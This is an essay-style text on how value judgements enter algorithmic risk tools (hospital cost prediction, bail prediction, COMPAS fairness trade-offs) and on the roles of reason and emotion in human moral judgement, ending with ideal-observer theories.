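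*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) summarises the general lessons Adelman later drew from the study. He distinguished judgements about what ought to be, judgements about what is or will be, and judgements that combine the two into a policy. In his view, policymakers should be responsible for the values and technical experts for the facts, with a formula to combine them. In Denver, the experts provided the factual judgements, but the policymakers only got as far as naming what mattered.

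### Rudner, Jeffrey and the neutral expert

The division of labour assumes that experts can do their part without making value judgements of their own. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied that scientists can do this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He was dissatisfied with the usual arguments for this view, such as that scientists value science, choose which problems to study and have human prejudices, because opponents could reply that none of this is part of scientific reasoning itself.

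Rudner considered accepting hypotheses a central part of a scientist's work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much better evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science, whether they notice or not.

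The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should say how probable they are and leave others to act on that probability. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey. A single decision to accept or reject the batch cannot serve them both, but if the laboratory reports the probability that it is safe, each can apply their own threshold.

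Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 99%, and so faces the same problem again. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence in something means accepting another hypothesis about that confidence. Jeffrey seems right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not first decided that the evidence for "70%" is good enough to act on.

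Jeffrey's reply is good advice for anyone designing a system to help with decisions. A program that reports a 40% risk lets the judge choose a threshold, whereas one that reports "dangerous" has already applied one. But the reply works less well for the steps that lead to the final number. The program's builders must decide which records to trust, how to treat missing ones and when the model is accurate enough to use. They can't attach a probability to every such choice and pass them all on to the judge. Many of these choices are morally trivial, like deleting a duplicate record. Others greatly affect people who never hear about them, and the most important is often the choice of what to predict.

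### Choosing what to predict

Hospitals in the United States have used software to find the patients with the greatest health needs, so that they could give them extra help with their care, such as more attention from nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program of this kind. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

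The program predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. But hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because black patients had poorer access to care. So a black patient was usually sicker than a white patient with the same score. At the score where the program automatically selected patients for the scheme, black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

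The program did well on the test its designers had set, and measuring its accuracy more carefully would only have confirmed this. But predicting cost gave less weight to illness that nobody had paid to treat. An insurer that wanted to reduce spending might have had reason to predict cost, but a hospital trying to help the sickest did not. The case supports Rudner's side, since what looked like pure forecasting involved a moral choice. It also gives the other side some support, because the researchers could locate the choice and change it. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%.

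Bail decisions involve a similar choice of target. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on several years of arrests in New York City. Judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the program predicted that. The researchers then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. They estimated that the city could have had up to 24.7% fewer missed appearances while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed appearances.

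A simulation like this lacks data on what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who had similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and used the program to select which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of the strict judges. The program still did better than the strict judges.

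Like the Denver bullet, the program offered improvements regardless of how one weighed the two mistakes. Someone who cares mostly about missed appearances and someone who cares mostly about needless jailing could both prefer it to the judges' existing decisions. They would still disagree about where to set the threshold, because the city could not have the full reduction in both missed appearances and jailing.

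However, the judges might have had a different goal from the program's. They had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1%, while jailing many with lower predicted risk. A different threshold for jailing cannot explain this, because even a lenient judge who ranked defendants as the program did would jail the riskiest first. Either the judges ranked risk badly, or they cared about something the program did not account for, such as violence or whether a defendant would lose a job. The researchers call the second possibility *omitted-payoff bias*. They repeated the comparison for other outcomes, including violent crime, and found that the program could reduce those too while jailing a smaller proportion of black and Hispanic defendants. This makes bad forecasting the more likely explanation, though no list of outcomes can include everything a judge might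 have considered.

### Two definitions of fairness

The most famous dispute about such tools concerns COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed to score defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were little more than half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

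Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race, because about the same proportion of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova proved that a tool cannot be fair in both senses when one group reoffends more often than the other, unless its predictions are perfect.

Her proof relates four quantities. The *base rate* is the proportion of a group who reoffend. *Precision* is the proportion of people rated high risk who reoffend, which is what Northpointe wanted to be equal. The *miss rate* is the proportion of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, and the *false-positive rate* is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. ProPublica had objected to differences in these last two. The definitions alone imply that:

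false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

A hypothetical tool predicts reoffending with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group reoffend, and a fifth of the second group do.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
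| Everyone rated high risk (so that 70% reoffend) | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 150 | 60 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a harmless person in the second. Nobody designed the tool to treat the groups differently. The first group has more reoffenders, so a tool with the same precision and miss rate in both groups wrongly rates more people high-risk in the first group, which also has fewer harmless people.

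In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was larger, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk. Some critics thought this cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found a large gap remained with a cutoff of 7.

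The conflict arises even without a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Suppose the scores are *calibrated* in each group, so that, for example, 40% of the group's members with a score of 40% reoffend. Each group's average score must then equal its base rate *p*, the share of its members who reoffend. Suppose also that reoffenders have the same average score *y* in both groups, and non-reoffenders the same average score *x*. Each group's average score is then *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, which must equal *p*. The same *x* and *y* can satisfy that equation for two different base rates only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means that the tool predicts perfectly.

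Designers can equalise the false-positive rates by setting a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate, but then two people with the same 45% risk might be treated differently, one jailed and the other sent home, because they belong to different groups. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that several definitions of fairness require different thresholds for different races. The policy that does most for public safety, for a given cost of detention, uses one threshold for everyone.

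Each definition addresses a real complaint. A harmless black defendant can object to being much more likely to be detained than a harmless white defendant. But if the court corrects this by using separate risk thresholds for each race, a white defendant can object to being in jail when a black defendant with the same risk is free. The base rates can also be challenged, because the records show arrests and charges rather than crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will seem to reoffend more often even if they behave no differently.

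Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", but statistics did a lot to clarify the dispute. Before the proofs, people could reasonably hope that a better-designed tool would satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe. Afterwards, it was clear that better engineering could narrow the conflict but not remove it while base rates differed and prediction was imperfect. Somebody therefore had to choose between the definitions of fairness, and if the court doesn't choose first, the company that sells the risk tool chooses for it.

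### Johnson against Moor

These cases bear on Moor's exception, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that people cannot follow this rule because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision-making. If she is right, instructing a machine to do only the technical work will not keep it from making decisions about values.

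Values might be intertwined with a computer's decisions in two ways, which create different problems. The first is that people build their values into a program without noticing, as the designers of the hospital software did when they chose to predict cost. This makes the boundary hard to see, but people still chose the values, not the computer. They chose badly, and other people later found and corrected the mistake. Moor could accept all of this and add that designers should look harder.

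The other possibility is more damaging to Moor. Suppose a hospital trains a program to imitate its doctors' past decisions about who gets the last ventilator. The program recommends a patient but makes no separate forecast of survival, and nobody has specified how it should weigh survival against, say, waiting time. It has learned some mixture of the doctors' predictions and priorities. Nobody in the hospital set those priorities, so in practice its recommendations settle them case by case.

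Researchers might try to recover the priorities afterwards. Hammond pioneered a method, now called *policy capturing*, in which researchers record a person's judgements on many cases and fit a formula to show how much weight the person gave each piece of information. The same method could work on a program. Dhami and Mumpower report that in one early test, such formulas predicted clinicians' judgements of new patients very well, with a median correlation of 0.85.

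But a weight in such a formula may reflect a belief, a value or both. A judge who releases a defendant with a 40% risk of offending may think that wrongful detention is as bad as wrongful release, and so detain only people whose risk is above 50%. Another judge may detain anyone above 25% but release the same defendant after wrongly estimating the risk at 20%. Because both judges make the same decision, an observer needs their risk estimates to tell them apart. With those estimates, the observer can infer something about the judges' values. A judge who releases people they estimate to be at 40% risk and detains people they estimate to be at 60% is acting as if releasing someone who would offend were between two-thirds and one and a half times as bad as detaining a harmless person.

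Johnson's objection is therefore strongest against systems that learn from finished decisions and weaker against those that people have designed in parts. A court can require a program to report the probability of a named outcome, while a legislature or the judge sets the threshold. Officials can also publish the priorities, as some health services do with the points that rank patients for a donated kidney. Once people have chosen the outcome, how serious each kind of mistake is and the definition of fairness, the remaining task is technical, and others can check it. If nobody has made those choices, the program's design or training data will determine them by default.

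This separation will never be complete, since some small value judgements will remain in how people collect and clean the data, but it may not have to be. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) discusses a proposed "science court" in which scientists would judge disputed factual claims. He argues that such a court only needs to remove the blatant value statements. That standard seems too low for a risk tool, because the choice to predict cost was not blatant to the people who made it. The separation should be good enough to expose the choices that change who gets help or who goes to jail.

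People often resist making such choices explicit. In 1970, Dawes proposed that the University of Oregon use a points system, based on defined measures of merit and need, to divide fellowship cuts among departments. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, the committee adopted such a system because it had realised that cutting fellowships on intuition was politically and ethically impossible. A department that lost money could then at least see which measure had counted against it and argue that the measure was wrong.

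## What do reason and emotion contribute to human moral judgement?

After people separate the moral part of a decision from the technical part, somebody still has to decide the moral part. One argument for not delegating it to machines is that moral judgement requires emotion, meaning a felt, evaluative response such as fear, guilt or compassion. This argument assumes that people's moral judgements depend on what they feel. Philosophers have disputed this for centuries, and since about 2000 psychologists have been testing it by scanning people's brains and exposing them to comedy clips or bad smells.

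*Sentimentalism* is the view that moral judgement ultimately rests on emotion, and *rationalism* is the view that it rests on reasoning. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, point out that many theorists give both a role in everyday moral thinking, so the dispute is mostly about which is more central.

### Hume and Kant

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that people can use reason to learn what causes what, but that reason alone cannot make them act. A driver who learns that the bridge ahead has collapsed will stop only if she wants to stay alive. Reason, Hume wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He concluded that moral judgements do not come from reason alone, because they can move people to act and reason alone cannot. He thought they came from feelings of approval and disapproval, which people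 have largely because they share, through sympathy, some of the pleasure or pain that an action causes others.

Kant held that reason alone can move people to act. His example is a man so numbed by his own troubles that he no longer feels sympathy for anyone, but who still helps a person in need because it is his duty. For Kant, this action has genuine moral worth. O'Leary, in *Reason and Emotion in the Moral Life*, explains that Kant wanted a universal source of moral motivation, and feelings depend too much on each person's history to provide one.

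A follower of Hume will answer that the numbed man must still have wanted something, perhaps just to do his duty. It is hard to see what observation would settle this, because a determined Humean can find a desire behind any action. Hume's other premise, that moral judgements always motivate, is also open to doubt. A severely depressed woman may judge that she ought to visit her mother and feel no motivation to go. If that is possible, the premise is false as stated, and Hume's argument needs at least some revision.

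### What experiments can settle

Experiments can show how people make moral judgements, but this alone does not show how they should make them. Joshua Greene, whose work started much of the recent research, calls his own conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The findings can still matter to someone deciding what to believe. If an experiment found that a bad smell in the courtroom made judges give longer sentences, we would discount the extra months because we already think that smells are irrelevant to punishment, a moral premise that did not come from the experiment.

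The descriptive question of how emotion contributes to moral judgement has several versions. An emotion might cause a moral judgement, result from it, or accompany it without affecting it, and a brain scan that detects emotion during judgement is consistent with all three. Emotion might also be necessary for children to acquire moral norms but not for adults to apply them. Some philosophers hold that a moral judgement consists partly or wholly of an emotion. Whether they are right depends on what should count as a moral judgement, so May and Kumar regard it as a philosophical question that experiments alone cannot answer.

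### Haidt's lawyer

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt revived interest in sentimentalism. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) proposed *social intuitionism*, a model that reverses the order in which people usually think they reason and judge. When a person hears about an action, a quick, automatic evaluation of it as good or bad comes to mind, and the judgement follows directly from this intuition. Reasoning usually comes afterwards, when the person has to justify the verdict. Haidt compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

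The model is "social" because the reasons people give can still change minds, though mostly other people's. The reasons I give for my verdict may trigger a new intuition in you, and seeing your disapproval may trigger one in me. Haidt thinks people only rarely reason their way to a different view in private.

Haidt's best-known evidence is *moral dumbfounding*. In one story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many people call this wrong and cite the risk of disabled children or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, they tend to run out of reasons but keep their verdict. He concludes that their verdict never depended on those reasons.

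May and Kumar reply that a person who cannot state a reason may still have reached the verdict by unconscious reasoning, much as English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. They add that people may not believe the act was harmless. Later studies found that people do see such taboo violations as harmful. An experimenter can stipulate that the siblings were fine, but a participant may reasonably think they took a terrible risk and were lucky, like a drunk driver who got home safely.

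### The switch and the footbridge

Greene's theory gives reasoning a larger role than Haidt's does. Greene developed it from a puzzle about runaway trolleys that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson had made famous. In the *switch* case, a trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to hit a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say you should hit the switch. In the *footbridge* case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push him off so that his body stops the trolley. Most people say you should not push him.

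Both actions kill one person and save five. Someone influenced by Kant might say that pushing uses the stranger as a means, whereas the person on the side track just happens to be there. But in another version of the case, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley now also uses that person as a means, yet most people still accept it.

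On Haidt's model, both verdicts come from intuition, and "five is more than one" is the reason people give afterwards for hitting the switch. In Greene's *dual-process theory*, a verdict can come from controlled reasoning, which here compares the number of deaths, or from an automatic emotional response to the thought of harming somebody at close quarters. The two sometimes conflict. Hitting a switch provokes little emotion, so people judge by the number of deaths. Pushing a man to his death provokes much more, and most people judge by that emotion instead. Those who approve of pushing have to override their emotional response.

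Researchers say someone makes a *utilitarian judgement* when they approve of a harm because it prevents a greater one, after the moral theory that people should bring about the best outcome overall. In practice, researchers record only whether people approve, not why. A person may approve of pushing one person to save five because they care a great deal about the five or because they care very little about the one.

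### Inside the scanner

For *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and four colleagues scanned two groups of nine people while each person answered 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as *personal* if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and did more than redirect an existing threat. Personal dilemmas included pushing the stranger and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The *impersonal* dilemmas included flipping the switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

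In both groups, personal dilemmas produced more brain activity than impersonal or non-moral ones in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, including parts of the medial frontal and posterior cingulate gyri. They produced less activity in parietal areas linked to working memory. Brain activity during impersonal moral dilemmas was more like that during non-moral dilemmas than that during personal ones.

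The link between these areas and emotion is less certain than it sounds. Five people in the first experiment also did a task with emotional words, and the words did not significantly activate these areas. Greene took this as a sign that the dilemmas had done more than expose people to upsetting words. It could also mean that the areas were involved in something other than emotion, such as imagining what another person thinks.

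Response times seemed to offer better evidence that emotion affects the verdict. If people who approve of pushing have to overrule an emotion, they should be slow to answer, just as people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. In the second group, people did take longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, and there was no such gap for the other dilemmas.

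But people may be slow to give any unusual answer. To check this, Greene included dilemmas in which most people approve of the harm. In one, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group in hiding unless someone smothers a crying baby. People who approved were still slower than people who rejected harms like pushing the stranger. This supports Greene's view, but the crying baby may be a harder problem than the footbridge. In 2009, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues reanalysed the response times for each dilemma and found that the difference between approving and rejecting came from a few cases in which nearly everyone quickly rejected an obviously unacceptable harm.

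In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), the psychologists Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested more directly whether utilitarian answers take deliberation. They asked people to answer each dilemma twice. People gave their first answer under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little capacity for careful thought. They then had time to reconsider. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had also given that answer first, so people do not usually need slow reasoning to overrule an initial refusal to do harm. Bago and De Neys suggest that both answers can come to mind at once and that the stronger intuition tends to determine the final answer. Their result is a problem for Greene's claim that utilitarian answers come from slow thinking, but it leaves open whether the refusal to push comes from emotion.

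### Patients who would push

One way to find out whether emotion affects moral judgement is to study people whose emotions have been changed by a brain injury. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people need for normal social emotions. The patients had generally normal intelligence and still knew what society counts as right and wrong. But they lacked the normal bodily reaction to disturbing pictures, and they felt much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than is normal. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

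Everyone answered 50 dilemmas of the kind Greene had used. The three groups did not differ significantly on the 18 non-moral dilemmas or the 11 impersonal ones. On the 21 personal ones, the patients were more likely to approve of the harm.

The researchers then divided the personal dilemmas into two sets. In eight of them, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the comparison groups were almost unanimous in rejecting the action, and the patients rejected all eight actions too. The difference between the groups came from the other 13, in which harming someone would benefit others, such as smothering a baby to save several people. Here the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients. If half the healthy group approved of an action, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 82% of the patients approved.

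Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on the rules they knew, such as saving as many people as possible and not hurting anyone. Abandoning a baby for convenience hurts the baby and saves nobody, so these rules clearly forbid it. When the rules conflict, most people feel a strong aversion to causing harm. Without that aversion, the patients more often chose to save the larger number.

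Six patients is a small sample, but other researchers have since found the same pattern. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of such studies, reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage choose the utilitarian option more often in extreme personal dilemmas and sweat less while deciding, a sign of weaker emotion. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more are less likely to endorse doing harm.

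However, patients with ventromedial damage are an imperfect test of judgement without emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. These patients refuse unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger. The injury weakens both their concern for others and their control over frustration. They also tend to judge an action by its outcome and neglect the intention behind it, so they may think a person who tries and fails to poison a colleague has done little wrong. This tendency might partly explain their approval of pushing.

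Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes, has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people and were more emotionally aroused as they decided. The arousal fits Greene's theory. But the hippocampus is better known for memory than for emotion, so a change in someone's answers after brain damage does not by itself show that the damaged area supplied an emotion.

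### Comedy clips and bad smells

Experimenters can also briefly change healthy people's feelings. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, reasoned that amusement might offset the horror of pushing a man off a bridge. They showed 79 people five minutes of either the comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village, and then presented both trolley cases. Of the 41 who watched the comedy, 10 approved of pushing, compared with 3 of the 38 who watched the documentary. The clip made no difference in the switch case, where about nine in ten people in each group were willing to divert the trolley.

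Greene's theory predicts this, but the result depends on a few people. If the clips had no effect, a gap this large would still turn up about one time in twenty. Three-quarters of the amused participants still refused to push.

Researchers have run far more experiments on disgust, partly because its effect on moral judgement is easier to isolate. People usually get angry because they think someone has done wrong, so anger already contains a moral judgement. Rotting food can disgust them even when no one has done anything wrong. In the earliest published experiment, from 2005, researchers hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular harmless word, such as "often". The participants then judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word. Later experimenters induced disgust with dirty desks, a toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting* and a novelty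 fart spray.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, gathered every experiment they could find on disgust and moral judgment, including 20 unpublished ones. Of the 51 studies, with 5,102 participants in total, 50 tested whether disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more severely. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. An effect this small means that the average disgusted participant is harsher than about 54% of the control group, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

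Even this estimate may be too high. Published studies averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that journals had been more likely to publish studies that found an effect. Chance should make small studies overestimate the true effect about as often as they underestimate it, but too many of the small published studies fell on the high side. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for the studies that seemed to be missing, the estimate was −0.01. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* describes two large samples, 1,412 people in total, in which induced disgust did not directly make judgements more severe.

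Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) report a much larger average effect in a newer review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, but they counted different things.

| | Landy and Goodwin | Salvo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of whether disgust increases severity | 50 | 101 |
| Unpublished studies | Included | Excluded |
| Correlational studies | Excluded | Included |
| Average effect, in standard deviations | 0.11, or −0.01 after correction | 0.40 overall, 0.30 for temporary disgust |

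Salvo and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, but they left out unpublished work, searched only up to October 2021 and counted political and religious attitudes alongside moral judgements. The effects they found also varied widely. Sights, sounds, smells and tastes had an average effect of 0.41, dirty surroundings had an effect of 0.05, and washing or reminders of cleanliness had none. The average was −0.03 when the disgust had no particular target and people were judging somebody else. That case is close to the original question of whether an unrelated feeling affects how people judge someone else's conduct. The two reviews hardly disagree on that question, and disgust probably makes a slight difference at most.

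People who are easily disgusted tend to judge moral wrongs more severely. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data on 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so sensitivity to disgust is associated with about 5% of the variation in moral severity. This doesn't show that disgust makes people strict. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice unwashed clothes and uncollected dog mess more often, and so feel disgusted more often.

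### The case for reasoning

The philosopher Joshua May argues in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that moral judgement depends mainly on reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, rather than on passing feelings. May and Kumar define reasoning in their chapter as forming new beliefs on the basis of existing ones, whether or not the person notices. For example, someone who resolved last week to avoid Mr Williams and ducks behind a wall on seeing him in the lobby has drawn an inference without stopping to think.

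Moral judgements show signs of inference of this kind. Suppose a woman puts sugar in a colleague's coffee, believing it is arsenic. Many people say she acted wrongly even though nobody was harmed, so they must have worked out what she believed and what she was trying to do. In another experiment, people's verdicts varied systematically with whether someone acted or merely failed to act, whether the harm was intended or a side effect, and whether there was physical contact. Participants could not always say which of these factors had influenced them.

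A study that Landy and Goodwin describe set disgust against concern about harm. Participants read about someone who could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. The best predictor of their verdicts was which choice they believed would do less harm. If the stronger emotion decided, their verdicts should have depended instead on whether they felt more disgust at the incest or more sympathy for the victim.

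Reasoning can also come first and produce the emotion. People who give up meat for moral reasons often come to find it disgusting, and they do not seem to have been unusually prone to disgust beforehand. Americans also grew more disgusted by smoking after they came to condemn the habit and the tobacco industry.

May's evidence does not rule out sentimentalism. A sentimentalist can reply that working out what the poisoner wanted already takes some empathy, and May and Kumar admit that the line between unconscious reasoning and emotional processing is very fine. Even if moral judgement does depend on reasoning, it would not follow that people judge well, because they can reason their way to conclusions that suit them. In one set of experiments, participants had to assign a pleasant task to themselves or to a stranger. Around 90% of those who said they would decide by tossing a coin in private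 ended up with the pleasant task. Those who had ignored the coin still rated their own choice as more moral than did people who had taken the task without tossing one.

### Are reason and emotion separate?

Emotions involve *appraisals*, which are evaluations of what is going on, although many of these experiments treat emotion as an outside influence on judgement. Fear involves seeing something as dangerous, and guilt involves thinking that one has done wrong. Horberg, Oveis and Keltner (2011), in *Emotions as Moral Amplifiers*, propose that different emotions therefore strengthen different moral judgements, depending on their core appraisals. In an experiment consistent with this, people who heard someone vomiting became harsher only about violations of purity, while people who heard an irritating noise became harsher about harm and unfairness.

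Appraisals can be corrected. A man who hears that a nurse has given his mother the wrong drug may be furious with her. If he then learns that the pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, his anger will probably shift to the pharmacist, because it depends on his belief about who was at fault. The belief and the anger worked together in leading him to blame the nurse. Aristotle similarly wrote that a virtuous person feels fear, anger and pity at the right times and towards the right people. If a feeling were only an impulse, it could vary in strength but could not be directed at the wrong person.

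Psychologists call an emotion *incidental* if something unrelated to the judgement causes it, such as a smell in the room, and *integral* if it is a response to the thing being judged. The disgust experiments tested incidental emotions. Hume's claim was about integral ones, since he thought that people disapprove of cruelty because of what they feel about it. The experiments therefore undermine the claim that unrelated feelings easily sway moral judgement, but they provide little evidence against Hume's.

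Integral emotions are much harder to test, because the obvious way to change how people feel about an action is to change the facts, which also changes what they reason about. One experiment kept the story the same but showed half of the participants a photograph of the person who would be harmed. According to *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?*, a set of lecture slides from 2025–26, the photograph increased people's reluctance to do harm, as the experimenters had predicted, but not their concern for the best outcome. Since only one changed, the photograph probably did more than make people answer more forcefully. It may have drawn their attention to the victim, which is one of the ordinary ways compassion affects a decision.

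People can also alternate between reasoning and emotion when making a moral judgement. The philosopher Peter Singer asks us to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Most people would feel guilty about walking on to save their clothes. Singer then asks how this differs from refusing a small donation that would save a child abroad. Someone might answer that many other people could give the money. So Singer adds a crowd of bystanders to the scene, and most people would still feel guilty about doing nothing. People use reasoning to compare the cases and alter the details, then consult their feelings to see whether each change matters.

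### When feelings change the verdict

The lecture slides compare disgust with bitterness. A bitter taste warns people that food may be poisonous, though some poisons are not bitter and some harmless drinks, such as coffee, are. It would be foolish to explain all our judgements about food by bitterness, or to ignore it.

Emotion in general seems to play a similar role in moral judgement. It makes the clearest difference when someone would have to injure one person directly to help others. The patients with ventromedial damage judged these cases differently from everyone else, but neither they nor anyone else needed strong social emotions to see that abandoning a baby for convenience is wrong. The evidence therefore counts against forms of sentimentalism in which every moral judgement needs a feeling at the time, and against forms of rationalism in which feelings only ever follow the judgement.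 It does not settle whether the aversion to pushing someone is a bias or a form of moral insight. Greene thinks people should sometimes distrust that aversion, but his view needs support from moral argument as well as brain scans.

Feelings could also matter more than a short experiment can detect. Someone who has often felt sorry for people in pain may come to believe that cruelty is wrong, then apply that belief for years without feeling much each time. A comedy clip or a bad smell would barely affect the resulting judgements, even though emotion helped to form the belief behind them. The six patients were adults when they were injured, and they had grown up with ordinary guilt and compassion. They could still apply the norms they had learned, but their cases don't show whether someone who had never had those feelings would have learned the same norms. Psychopathy is closer to that case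 because it begins in childhood.

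## Would moral judgement be better without emotion?

Emotion may change some moral verdicts for the worse, in which case a machine without emotions might judge better than a person. Zargar (2025), in *On the Relation of Emotion and Moral Capacity in Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, calls this the argument from emotional hijacking. The argument is that passions divert people from reasoning and acting morally, which cannot happen to a machine that has none. One writer she cites thinks such a machine could even be a moral guide for humans.

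The strength of the argument for removing emotion from moral judgement depends on which errors emotion is supposed to cause. It might make people favour their friends, give too little weight to large numbers, misjudge new problems, punish a teenager more harshly after a football loss, or shoot civilians in a panic. Removing emotion would not remedy all of these equally well.

### The ideal observer

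In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral claims as claims about how an *ideal observer* would react. Roughly, an action is right if this observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth accepted that any plausible description of this observer would be "a partial description of God".

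Firth's observer is "dispassionate" in the sense that he lacks emotions directed at particular individuals as such, like jealousy or personal hatred. A judge can be dispassionate in this sense while angry at cruelty, whoever commits it, but not while angry with the defendant for having once jilted her sister. Firth mentions a stronger version, in which the observer has no emotions at all. A computer might easily meet this version, and it comes closer to Kant's idea of a purely rational being, but impartiality does not require it.

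The stronger version also creates a problem for the theory, because if the observer's reactions determine what is right, an observer who knew everything and reacted to nothing would leave every action neither right nor wrong. Anyone who wants an emotionless observer therefore has to explain what approval is when nobody feels it. *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (Rankin, 2010) gives another reason for the observer to be passionate, that passion motivates action. This reason matters less for a judge, whose rulings other people carry out.

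Adam Smith had described an impartial judge with feelings two centuries earlier. In his theory, we approve of another person's reaction if it matches what we feel when we imagine being in their situation. Real bystanders are often ill-informed or have a stake in the outcome, so people learn to imagine an *impartial spectator*, who still judges by sympathy but has corrected it for ignorance and self-interest. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe prefers this spectator to Firth's nearly divine observer because people can construct it from their ordinary experience of judging and being judged, whereas it is unclear how anybody could find out how Firth's observer would react.

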